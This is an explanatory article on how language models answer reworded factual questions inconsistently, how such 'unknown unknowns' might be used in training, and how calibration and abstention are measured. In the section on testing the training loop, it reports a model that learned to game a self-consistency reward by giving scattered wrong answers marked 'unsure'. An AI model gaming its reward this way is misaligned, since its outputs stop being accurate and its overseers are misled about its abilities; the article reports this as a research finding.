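# Training language models on questions they answer inconsistently, and what it does to their calibration

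## What is an unknown unknown for a language model, and why train on one?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how text continues. People use these models to look up facts, and a model will usually answer in the same tone whether or not its training supplied the fact. An unknown unknown for a language model is a question that it cannot answer correctly and does not recognise as beyond it. Researchers have tried several ways of finding such questions and training models on them, partly in the hope of improving calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

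Rewording a question is one way to look for unknown unknowns. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked seven models for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages, using 32 wordings for each person. When Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, was given "The precise date Eva Green was born, using the YYYY-MM-DD format, is", it answered 1980-02-06 for the actor. With "exact" in place of "precise" it answered 1980-03-06, and with "precise birth date of Eva Green" it answered 1980-08-06. None of these answers included a hedge, and at most one can be right. Jacomy and Borra had reduced the randomness in the model's output to almost nothing, so the differences came from the wording. When the original wording began with a lowercase "t", the model wrote that the date is not known and then immediately gave 6 July 1980.

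Larger and newer models are less likely to fail when a question is reworded, but they still do. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions so that the meaning stays the same but the model answering them gets them wrong. Of the questions in the factual dataset SimpleQuestions that OpenAI's GPT-5 had answered correctly, it got 9.9% wrong after a single rewording and 26.0% wrong on at least one of five rewordings. For Qwen2.5-3B, a far smaller model, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%. These rewordings were optimised to cause failures, so people asking in their own words would presumably see fewer.

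All of this is paraphrase inconsistency, in which a model gives answers with different meanings to rewordings of one question. Sampling inconsistency is separate: a model can give different answers to the same wording because chat systems normally choose their words partly at random. When Jacomy and Borra asked ChatGPT the same question about the singer Jon Micah Sumrall in five fresh chats, they got five birth dates between 1977 and 1980, none of which matched the one on Wikipedia.

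### Having a fact and being aware of it

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a press briefing on 12 February 2002. His remark appears in *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018). He named known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, but left out the fourth combination, the unknown known.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) apply all four categories to language models in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*. They sort questions by whether the model holds the fact in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and whether it is aware of holding it. "Aware" need only mean that the output carries some usable signal, such as an "I don't know". A known known is a fact that the model has and gives. An unknown known is a fact that is in the parameters but that the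 model fails to produce. With a known unknown, the model lacks the fact and admits it. With an unknown unknown, the model lacks the fact but answers anyway. Chen and colleagues place most hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that the model has made up, in this last category. They attribute the problem to how models learn, because both the initial training and the later training on instructions reward a model for reproducing the supplied text, which gives it little practice in admitting ignorance.

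A language model may have some internal sign that it doesn't know an answer, even when a reader can't tell from the text. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the model names Auckland as New Zealand's largest city with a probability of 1.0, and names "Numbersixvalor" as the winner of the 2013 Grand National with a probability of 0.07, yet the two answers look equally sure to a reader. If the internal sign exists, training might teach the model to express it.

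Terminology varies between papers. In *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023), "known unknowns" are questions to which nobody, not just the model, has the answer. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the model one marker for a question that has a single right answer the model cannot confidently produce, and another for a question too ambiguous or underspecified for anyone to settle. The distinction matters when a question is reworded, because a model's answer can change even when its knowledge has no gap. For example, if two people share a name, a model that has both birth dates may give one date under one wording and the other under the next.

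### Three definitions under one name

Some researchers identify unknown unknowns by wrong answers. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) sorts questions by the share of a model's responses that are correct. If that share is below a lower threshold, the paper treats the question as one where the model "does not know that it does not know". In the band above it, the model is taken to have the knowledge but be unsure of it. The test measures only accuracy, so the paper is assuming that the model is unaware of its failures. This assumption rests on the view that a model cannot tell such questions apart before it is trained to.

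Jacomy and Borra regard inconsistency as the form that ignorance takes in a language model. They measure it by the probability that two of the 32 outputs, drawn at random, are the same, which requires no answer key.

A third approach is to generate the questions. *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (Sahoo, 2026) uses Qwen3-14B to combine pairs of questions from seven fields, including physics, medicine and law, into 7,347 new questions that are meant to be too hard for a specialist in any single field. Sahoo doesn't report checking that the model gets them wrong. It may well answer them correctly, since its training covers both fields in a pair.

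These tests pick out different questions. Falcon-7B, another of the models that Jacomy and Borra tried, gave the same wrong birth date for Roman Tesfaye under every wording. A consistent error like this is a clear unknown unknown, but a test based on rewording misses it. Yu and colleagues report the opposite case, in which Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered "Greek" to a question in its original form, then "film" to one rewording and "English" to another. The model is inconsistent, but it can produce the right answer, so the question is closer to an unknown known. A manufactured question might combine law and physics by asking how a factory's liability for a polluted well depends on the speed at which a solvent moves through clay, and a model might still answer it correctly under every wording.

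Sahoo's own data suggest that manufactured questions overlap only loosely with questions a model answers inconsistently. A classifier sorted 300 joined questions, 300 ordinary exam questions and 300 hardened versions of exam questions into those three types, using only how far a model's responses to rewordings of each question diverged. It was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

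It seems best to reserve the term "unknown unknown" for questions that a model gets wrong without recognising that they are beyond it. Inconsistent answers are a symptom that may help identify such questions, and combining two fields in one question is a way to produce candidates.

### The training loop

Inconsistency is an attractive symptom to use because it is easy to observe. As Jacomy and Borra point out, someone who asks a model a real question doesn't usually know the right answer, but can always see whether the model's answers agree. Agreement is also somewhat informative. In their experiment, GPT-4 was right in 54.4% of all its outputs, and in 90.8% of the cases where it gave the same date for every wording of the question. A training procedure based on this idea would work as follows.

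1. Collect questions, from an existing dataset or from the model itself.
2. Reword each question and check that the meaning has survived. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings and discarded near-copies. They then kept a rewording only if GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, found the meaning unchanged and a separate model found that each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed with the result for 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the dataset.
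3. Have the model answer every wording, and compare the answers. In *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) a language model takes the answers one at a time and adds each to an existing group if it matches an answer there, or else starts a new group.
4. Select the questions whose answers fall into more than one group. In *RoParQ* (2025), Minjoon Choi does something close to this with multiple-choice questions, picking those whose rewordings draw inconsistent confidence from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
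5. Attach a target to each selected question, that is, the response the model should learn to give.
6. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on these examples.
7. Test it again, on fresh questions with known answers.

No published experiment seems to reword questions, select the ones a model answers inconsistently, fine-tune on those, and then measure calibration against true answers. Yu and colleagues reword questions and fine-tune, but they train on questions whether or not the model was inconsistent on them, and they measure accuracy, not calibration. Chen and colleagues select questions by the model's internal probabilities instead of by rewording. Sahoo creates questions instead of selecting them.

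Jacomy and Borra doubt that such training can work at all. They argue that whatever a model learns to say about its own knowledge is also an output, so it will vary with the wording of the question as its other outputs do. They add that learning can improve correctness but not consistency. Results from Yu and colleagues count against this second claim. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reworded questions paired with correct answers, the share of SimpleQuestions items it got right under every rewording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it got right under at least one fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The gap between the two shares shrank by almost half. But Yu and colleagues trained the model's answers, not its statements about what it knows, so their results don't address the main objection.

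### Five possible targets

Everything after the selection step depends on what the model learns to output. There are five candidates for that output, and each would probably affect calibration differently.

- The correct answer should help where the model already produces it under some wordings. Where the fact is new to the model, the lesson may instead be to answer flatly without grounds.
- The majority answer makes the model more consistent, and probably more confident, without making it more accurate. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of questions right on the factual benchmark SimpleQA in the original wording, and that the majority answer across wordings was right for 38.4%.
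- "I don't know" should remove many confident errors, at the price of some questions that the model could have answered. It is also all or nothing, and gives no degrees of confidence.
- A confidence figure acts on calibration directly, provided that the figure comes from how often the model is right. A figure taken from how often its answers agree will be too high for every consistent error.
- A description of what is missing could tell a user or a search system where to look next. Its effect on calibration is hard to predict, since a model can describe a gap fluently whether or not the gap exists.

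Chen and colleagues compared two of these targets on Llama2-Chat-7B, using training questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. They trained one version on correct answers and another to admit ignorance on questions beyond the original model's knowledge. On test questions that the original model had got wrong, the first version answered correctly or admitted ignorance in 6.2% of cases, and the second did so in 78.0%. But the second version also lost more of the correct answers. Of the questions that the original model had got right, it still answered 80.8% correctly, against 93.9% for the first version. On Natural Questions, a dataset not used in the training, it kept only 45.5% of the original model's correct answers, which suggests that it had learned to be cautious but not much about where its knowledge ends.

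### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

One of the two main ways to carry out the training step is supervised fine-tuning, in which each example is a question with a finished response. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that each piece of the response becomes more probable given what came before. The model learns to imitate whatever response it is given, and the procedure doesn't check whether that response fits what the model has stored.

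Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses. The model writes an answer, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. No one has to write ideal responses in advance, but what the model learns depends on what the rule rewards. In Sahoo's setup, the model fills in a form, naming the missing knowledge, listing the concepts needed, proposing a search query and stating how confident it is that it lacks the knowledge. Half of the reward depends on how well the query matches reference terms, 30% on the number of concepts listed and 20% on valid formatting. The stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so the reward doesn't train the model to state it accurately.

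Both Sahoo and Yu and colleagues use a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the program compares each one's score with the average of the group. In the standard version the result, known as the advantage, is

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose that four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes the first response more probable and the other three less probable. Because each score is compared with the group's average, the program doesn't need a second model to estimate the expected score, as older methods do. The calculation usually also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

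If all four responses are wrong and score 0, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. With a reward for correct answers, GRPO can therefore only train the model on questions it sometimes gets right, so it doesn't correct unknown unknowns, which the model consistently gets wrong. Supervised fine-tuning can train on these questions, but someone has to supply the right answers.

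## How is a model's knowledge of its own limits measured?

A model can show the limits of its knowledge by attaching a confidence to each answer or by declining to answer. To score confidence, an evaluator needs an answer key and a number for every answer. The number can be the probability the model assigns to its own words, the share of its sampled answers that agree, or a figure the model states when asked. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two recent models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to state their confidence as a percentage before they attempted a question and again after they had seen their own answer.

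### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

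A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each confidence with the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)².

A lower Brier score is also better, and a model whose confidence is always 0.5 scores 0.25. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and random confidences would score 0.5.

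Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6. Three answers in each group are right.

- For the calibration error, the gap is 0.3 in the 0.9 bin and 0 in the 0.6 bin. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the error is 0.15.
- For the Brier score, each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. The total is 2.85, and dividing by ten gives 0.285.
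- For AUROC, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in six pairs and the lower in six, and the other twelve are ties. Counting ties as half gives 12 ÷ 24, or 0.5.

Suppose the model now gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. The calibration error falls to 0 because six of the ten answers are right, so a model can be perfectly calibrated just by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The Brier score improves to 0.24, but AUROC is still 0.5 because identical confidences don't distinguish the six right answers from the four wrong ones.

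A model can also have a perfect AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives a confidence of 0.99 to each of its six right answers and 0.98 to each of its four wrong ones, AUROC is 1, but the calibration error is about 0.39 with all ten answers in one bin. Someone who knew this pattern could catch every mistake by setting a cut-off between 0.98 and 0.99.

Poor calibration is also easy to correct when discrimination is good. An evaluator can fit an increasing curve that maps the model's raw scores to its success rates on questions with known answers, then use that curve to correct later scores. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) uses one such method, Platt scaling. The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. If fine-tuning lowers a model's calibration error without raising its AUROC, rescaling might have achieved the same result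 without changing the model. A higher AUROC is harder to achieve and is stronger evidence that the model can distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't.

Calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence and five at 0.3, and three in each group are right. With a separate bin for each group, the calibration error is 0.3. With a single bin, the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out and the error is 0.

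Current models can also be better calibrated on one subject but better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on another. Kale asked GPT-5.4 for its confidence after each answer on 750 trivia questions and 500 mathematics problems. Its calibration error was lower on the trivia (0.194, compared with 0.315 on the mathematics), but it was worse at identifying its mistakes there, with an AUROC of 0.606 compared with 0.751. Discrimination also depends on when the model is asked. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 when it estimated its chances before starting and 0.791 when it gave its confidence after answering.

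### Scoring abstention

People who use a chat model rarely see a confidence figure. They see an answer or an "I don't know", and an evaluator has to decide how much credit to give each. Counting only correct answers treats a wrong answer the same as an abstention. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about real-world entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave a description that matched the entity 38.80% of the time. But Gemma made something up in 58.67% of cases and Llama in only 30.00%, because Llama abstained from nearly a third of the questions and Gemma from hardly any.

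Counting only wrong answers is a poor measure, because a model can avoid them all by refusing every question. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist, and the models that abstained most on those also tended to abstain more on real concepts. A test made up only of invented concepts would give the highest score to the model that abstains most, even if it also abstains on real ones.

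A common compromise is to report accuracy on only the questions the model chose to answer. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, object to this with an example. A model answers all 2,500 questions in a dataset and gets 70% right. After fine-tuning, it answers only ten and gets 70% of those right. Its accuracy by this measure is unchanged, but the model is now almost useless.

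Their alternative is the accuracy-engagement distance (AED). Let D be the number of questions, C the number that the model answers correctly and I the number that it answers incorrectly. The rest are abstentions. An ideal model has C = D and I = 0, and the AED is the distance from that point, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

AED = √[(I² + (D − C)²) ÷ (2D²)].

The model that answers everything (I = 750, C = 1,750) scores 0.30, and the model that answers ten questions (I = 3, C = 7) scores 0.71. Lower scores are better, although one sentence in the paper reverses the direction. A model that gets every question wrong scores 1, and one that always abstains scores 0.71.

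The squaring can reward a cautious model for guessing, a side effect that Tjandra and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a model gets 1,000 of the 2,500 questions right and 100 wrong, and abstains from 1,400. The 1,500 questions it didn't answer correctly count far more in the formula than its 100 errors. On average, it would improve its AED by guessing at any question where it has more than about a 6% chance of being right, even though it is supposed to be learning to say "I don't know".

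In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) instead compare the trained model with the same model before training. They call a question known if the model answered it correctly before training and unknown if it did not, and then tally how the trained model responds to each kind.

| | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
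| Known question | N1 | N2 | N3 |
| Unknown question | – | N4 | N5 |

From these counts they calculate two F1 scores. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low. For answering, precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of known questions that it still gets right. For abstaining, precision is the share of abstentions that fall on unknown questions, and recall is the share of unknown questions on which it abstains. Written out:

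F1 for answering = 2N1 ÷ (2N1 + 2N2 + N3 + N4)

F1 for abstaining = 2N5 ÷ (N3 + N4 + 2N5).

The overall score, F1 for reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two.

For example, a test might contain 60 known questions and 40 unknown ones. The trained model answers 50 of the known questions correctly, answers 2 wrongly and abstains from 8. It abstains from 30 of the unknown questions and answers 10 wrongly. Its F1 is 0.82 for answering and 0.77 for abstaining, and its overall score is 0.79. A model that abstains from all 100 questions gets 0.57 for abstaining but 0 for answering, so its overall score is 0. A model that never abstains also gets 0 overall, however much it knows. The score is therefore useful for comparing two trained models but not for deciding whether training was worthwhile, since the starting model may never abstain.

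An and Xu point out a worse fault in an earlier measure, the reliability score. The score is a weighted average of accuracy and the share of responses that are not wrong, with weights that depend on how often the model answers. When every question is unanswerable, a model that correctly abstains every time scores 0, while one that makes up an answer half the time scores 0.25.

The table has a dash where it should count questions that the model got wrong before training and gets right afterwards. In An and Xu's main experiment, Llama3-8B-Instruct went from 48.8% to 59.4% correct on the dataset used for training and testing, so at least a tenth of the test questions belonged in that cell. That is a lot to leave out when the procedure might teach a model new facts as well as caution.

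### How often frontier models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, uses a simpler rule in its factual test AA-Omniscience. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This is a direct estimate of how often a model answers wrongly when it should have abstained.

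In the October 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of the 32% it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and only about 5% wrong, so it gave fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 but was much better at declining to answer when it didn't have the right one.

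Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. But it was not among the top three on net score, so with so few wrong answers, it must have got fewer than half of the questions right. Small models can also have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. In September, on the previous edition of the test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis board, 1%. It is a very small model that presumably refused to answer nearly every question.

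The most accurate models show signs of progress. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the Artificial Analysis board, at 57%, and a net score of 20. Of every 100 questions, it failed to get 43 right, and it gave wrong answers to about 37 of those. The October edition dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with April's. Even so, the most knowledgeable models still guess more often than they abstain, and the Gemini results suggest that this is due more to training than to a limit on what is possible.

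AA-Omniscience records no confidence figures, so it can show that a model answers too readily but not whether the model was 55% or 99% confident when it answered.

### SelfAware and KUQ

Many papers instead test self-knowledge with questions that nobody can answer. They often use SelfAware, a dataset from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). It contains 1,032 questions that three annotators all considered unanswerable, selected from 2,858 candidates collected from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. It also contains 2,337 answerable questions from existing question-answering datasets, chosen because they were the closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

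*Knowledge of Knowledge* uses a dataset called Known Unknown Questions (KUQ). According to the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), KUQ has 6,884 questions, half of them unanswerable. Crowd workers wrote some of the questions and others come from SelfAware, so good results on both benchmarks are not fully independent.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that SelfAware doesn't measure self-knowledge, because each question has the same label for every model. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable however much a model has read about mountains, and a person could sort the dataset using reading comprehension alone. Their argument seems right, at least for unknown unknowns as the term is used here, which depend on what a particular model can and can't answer.

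Telling the answerable questions in SelfAware and KUQ from the unanswerable ones takes little reading comprehension. Kamiński and colleagues took 600 questions from each benchmark, half answerable and half not, and trained a simple classifier on word counts, without using a language model. The classifier gives more weight to rare words and ignores word order. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on both benchmarks, and 0.89 to 0.91 when trained on one and tested on the other. Both benchmarks take their answerable questions from factual quizzes and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere, and the two kinds of question use different words.

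A high score on these benchmarks may therefore show only that a model recognizes the style of unanswerable questions. Kamiński and colleagues tested whether six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) represent anything more. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden state (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) just before it starts to answer. On the original SelfAware questions, the probes were almost perfect, at about 0.995. After the team removed the part of the hidden state that word counts could predict, the probes still reached 0.81 to 0.92, and the questions that the word-count classifier had got wrong remained separable at 0.98 to 0.99. So the models seem to represent something about unanswerable questions beyond the words used in them.

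The correction also weakened the evidence that models represent "nobody knows this" separately from "this problem leaves something out". That evidence came from probes trained on SelfAware, which had performed at about chance, 0.46 to 0.57, on mathematics problems with missing information. After the correction, their score on those problems rose above 0.65 in three of the six models, and Kamiński and colleagues now consider it unresolved whether models separate the two. They also warn that their correction reduces the effect of style without eliminating it. The remaining signal is still about the question, so it does not answer the objection from Seo and colleagues.

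Better-matched questions would help. In another dataset Kamiński and colleagues used, every question appears twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a similar passage that doesn't. The word-count classifier scored 0.48 there, no better than chance. For factual knowledge, the alternative is to use ordinary questions and label each one by whether the model being tested gets it right. But Seo and colleagues note that if a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can learn to distrust history questions without learning anything about which historical facts the model has. Yes-or-no questions offer a similar shortcut, because a guess is right half the time. To correct for such shortcuts, Seo and colleagues estimate how well a predictor could do from the question alone and subtract that from its score.

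Some papers make the problem worse by using only part of the benchmark. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tests models only on SelfAware's unanswerable questions and reports how often they refuse, so a model that refused every question would score 100%.

### What a test of the training loop needs

Testing the training loop requires correct answers to compare against, even if the questions were selected without them. A test based only on agreement among the model's answers would count consistent errors as knowledge. In Jacomy and Borra's experiment, for example, about 9% of the birth dates that GPT-4 gave with full consistency were wrong.

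The test also shouldn't reuse the signal that drove the training. If the training rewards a model for agreeing with itself, as KnowRL does, then better agreement afterwards shows only that the training worked as designed. A model that answered "Paris" to every question would agree with itself perfectly. An and Xu found a similar problem. Part of their reward is for saying "sure" when most of the model's sampled answers agree and "unsure" when they don't. With that reward and no separate reward for accuracy, the model learned to give scattered wrong answers and mark them "unsure", which earned the reward. They detected this because they also checked the model's answers against the correct ones, and its F1 for answering was close to zero.

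Test questions need to come from sources other than the training data, and rewordings of a training question don't count as new. R-Tuning, one of the methods An and Xu compare, trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong. Llama3-8B-Instruct trained this way had an overall F1 of 79.0 out of 100 on ParaRel, its training dataset, and 49.5 on TriviaQA. Seo and colleagues offer a likely explanation. On ParaRel, a Llama model of the same size gets nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others, so a model could do well by learning which domains to avoid.

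New sources should also test different knowledge. Kale translated the English test questions into Marathi, an Indian language, and found the models' calibration largely unchanged, but it was much worse on 201 questions that Marathi speakers wrote from local news. The translations alone would have made the models' confidence look more reliable than it was.

Labels that mark questions as known or unknown to a model go out of date as the model changes. An and Xu list their scores' dependence on the model's earlier knowledge as a limitation, and it becomes serious over several rounds of training. A question that was unknown at the start may be known by the third round. Abstaining from it would then be a mistake, but an evaluator using the original labels would count it as a success. The evaluator could relabel the questions after each round by making the current model attempt all of them, without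 allowing refusals. The Brier score, AUROC and the accuracy-engagement distance avoid the problem because they need only the true answers.

Accuracy is also worth reporting next to calibration error. If a model's stated confidence is always 90% and its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, its calibration error falls from 0.3 to 0.2, although the model has learned nothing about its limits.

Training on almost any set of "I don't know" examples will probably make a model more cautious, so the loop also needs a control model trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions, with the same share of refusals. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether selecting the inconsistent questions made any difference. Kamiński and colleagues used a similar control in a related experiment, where a probe determined when a model should stop and ask the user for missing information. Information was actually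 missing in 74% to 88% of these interruptions, compared with 54% to 58% of interruptions made equally often but at random.

An ordinary instruction worked better than the probe for Qwen3.5-9B on single questions. The model answered correctly or refused appropriately 38% of the time by default, 59% when the probe decided whether it should abstain, and 64% when one line added to the prompt told it to abstain if it couldn't answer.

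## Does changing its answer under rewording show that a model does not know?

The training loop selects questions that a model answers differently when they are reworded. Inconsistent answers are a fairly good sign that the model doesn't know the answer, as long as the rewordings keep the question's meaning. Consistent answers are a less reliable sign that the model knows the answer, and they probably become less reliable as models improve.

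### From a set of answers to a number

*Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early detector based on rewording. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT was asked who had written the lyrics of the Indian patriotic song "Kadam Kadam Badhaye Ja" and named Ravi Shankar Sharma. When asked who the song's lyricist was, it named Pyarelal Santoshi. The right answer is Vanshidhar Shukla. The detector scores this kind of disagreement in four steps.

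1. The model rewords the question ten times. Its temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words, is high at this stage so that the rewordings differ. The same model then discards any rewording that it judges to have a different meaning.
2. The model answers every version at temperature zero, which removes nearly all of the randomness.
3. The model compares pairs of answers and labels each pair "Same" or "Contradicted". A program uses these labels to sort the answers into groups.
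4. The program computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

If there are n answers and group k contains n_k of them, the entropy is

entropy = −Σ (n_k ÷ n) × ln(n_k ÷ n).

Zhao and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, but they take higher values to mean more varied answers, so they must mean the usual version. Suppose that five rewordings produce the answers A, A, A, B and C. The groups hold 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of the answers, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32, or about 0.95 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For five answers, entropy ranges from 0 when all are identical to ln 5, about 1.61, when all are different.

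Zhao and colleagues also compute a simpler measure, the share of the other answers that match the answer to the original question. In the example this is 0.5 if the original wording produced A, and 0 if it produced B or C. Jacomy and Borra use another simpler measure, the probability that two answers drawn at random are the same, which here is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. None of these measures depends on which answer is correct. The entropy, for example, is 0.95 whether the correct answer is A, C or something the model never produced.

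Grouping by meaning matters because "USA" and "the United States" would otherwise count as a disagreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the standard measure that does this, semantic entropy. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and its formula is

semantic entropy(x) = −Σ P(c | x) × ln P(c | x),

where x is the question, c is a group of answers with the same meaning, and P(c | x) is the probability that the model's answer falls in that group. If an evaluator can see the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, P(c | x) comes from adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group. Otherwise the evaluator uses the group's share of the sampled answers, as in the example above. Using word probabilities has a drawback that Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge: words that don't affect the answer still influence the score.

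### Variation from wording and variation from chance

Semantic entropy normally measures sampling inconsistency, whereas Zhao and colleagues turn off random sampling and measure paraphrase inconsistency. A model can show either without the other. If it always gives 1979 as a birth year under one wording and always gives 1980 under another, the semantic entropy for each wording is zero. If it instead gives 1980 in 60% of samples and 1979 in 40% under every wording, it will answer 1980 under every wording at temperature zero.

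When an evaluator rewords a question and leaves random sampling on, both the wording and the randomness can change the answers. *Compared to What?* (2026) accounts for this by first measuring how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. In its tests on medical triage decisions, the answers varied significantly more than this baseline in only 14 of 24 combinations of prompt change, task and model.

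Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, separate the two by taking several samples under each of several wordings. They turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use the fact that

total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the averages of the wordings.

The ratio of the last term to the total estimates how much of the variation comes from wording. Averages of a few random samples differ by chance, so even if a model ignores wording completely, Cox and colleagues expect a ratio of about 33% with three samples per wording. On TriviaQA with four wordings, the ratio was 44.2% for Llama 2's base model, which has learned only to continue text, and 46.3% for the version trained for chat. Both are above 33%, so wording did affect the answers, but it accounted for less than half of the variation.

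Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, offer a mathematical reason to expect rewording and resampling to give similar results. Take a question with two plausible answers, A and B. The model represents the question internally as a vector z, and at temperature zero it answers A if a weighted sum of the entries, w·z, is positive. A rewording shifts the vector by some amount ε, so the answer is still A if w·z + w·ε is positive. If w·ε varies from one rewording to the next according to the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, then

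share of rewordings answered A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w·z)).

The right-hand side is also the probability that the model assigns to A when it samples its answer. Under this assumption, many rewordings at temperature zero would give the same probability as many samples of a single wording. Yang and colleagues found a roughly logistic distribution when they checked one model, Mistral-7B, on one dataset. But rewordings may not shift the vector by the right amount. The model would look too confident if the edits were small and too unsure if they were drastic.

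### How well rewording detects wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues tested their detector on six datasets but reworded the questions in only two, the factual sets FaVIQ and ComQA. For multiple-choice questions they changed the order of the options, and for arithmetic problems they changed people's names. They scored the detector by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector ranks wrong answers above right ones. A detector that ranks answers at random gets a score about equal to the share of answers that are wrong. For GPT-4 on ComQA, random ranking scored 23.0 out of 100, agreement among repeated samples scored 37.3, and rewording scored 59.0. For Llama 2 13B, repeated samples scored higher than rewording, 65.3 to 52.4.

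The comparison gave rewording an advantage, because the researchers fitted the rewording detector to questions with known answers but did not fit the sampling score. They also ran a fairer comparison on the two open models, fitting both detectors and giving both a measure of how unusual the question's wording was. On ComQA, rewording then scored 67.0 to sampling's 60.0 for Vicuna-13B, and 52.4 to sampling's 54.1 for Llama 2. With only 200 test questions per dataset, these results don't settle which signal is better.

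Cox and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the total number of answers fixed. They asked GPT-3.5 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and measured the AUROC of semantic entropy. Twelve answers to a single wording gave 0.801, and three answers to each of four wordings gave 0.831. One answer to each of six wordings gave 0.803, about the same as twelve answers to a single wording. On Natural Questions the gain from rewording was smaller, from 0.611 to 0.633 at best.

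The gain also depended on how the model had been trained. With the variance measure described above, spreading twelve answers over six wordings raised the AUROC of Llama 2's chat version on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836. The base model's AUROC rose only from 0.875 to 0.881. The training that turned Llama 2 into a chat assistant seems to have made its answers depend more on the wording of the question. Since people mostly use chat models, this is an argument for rewording.

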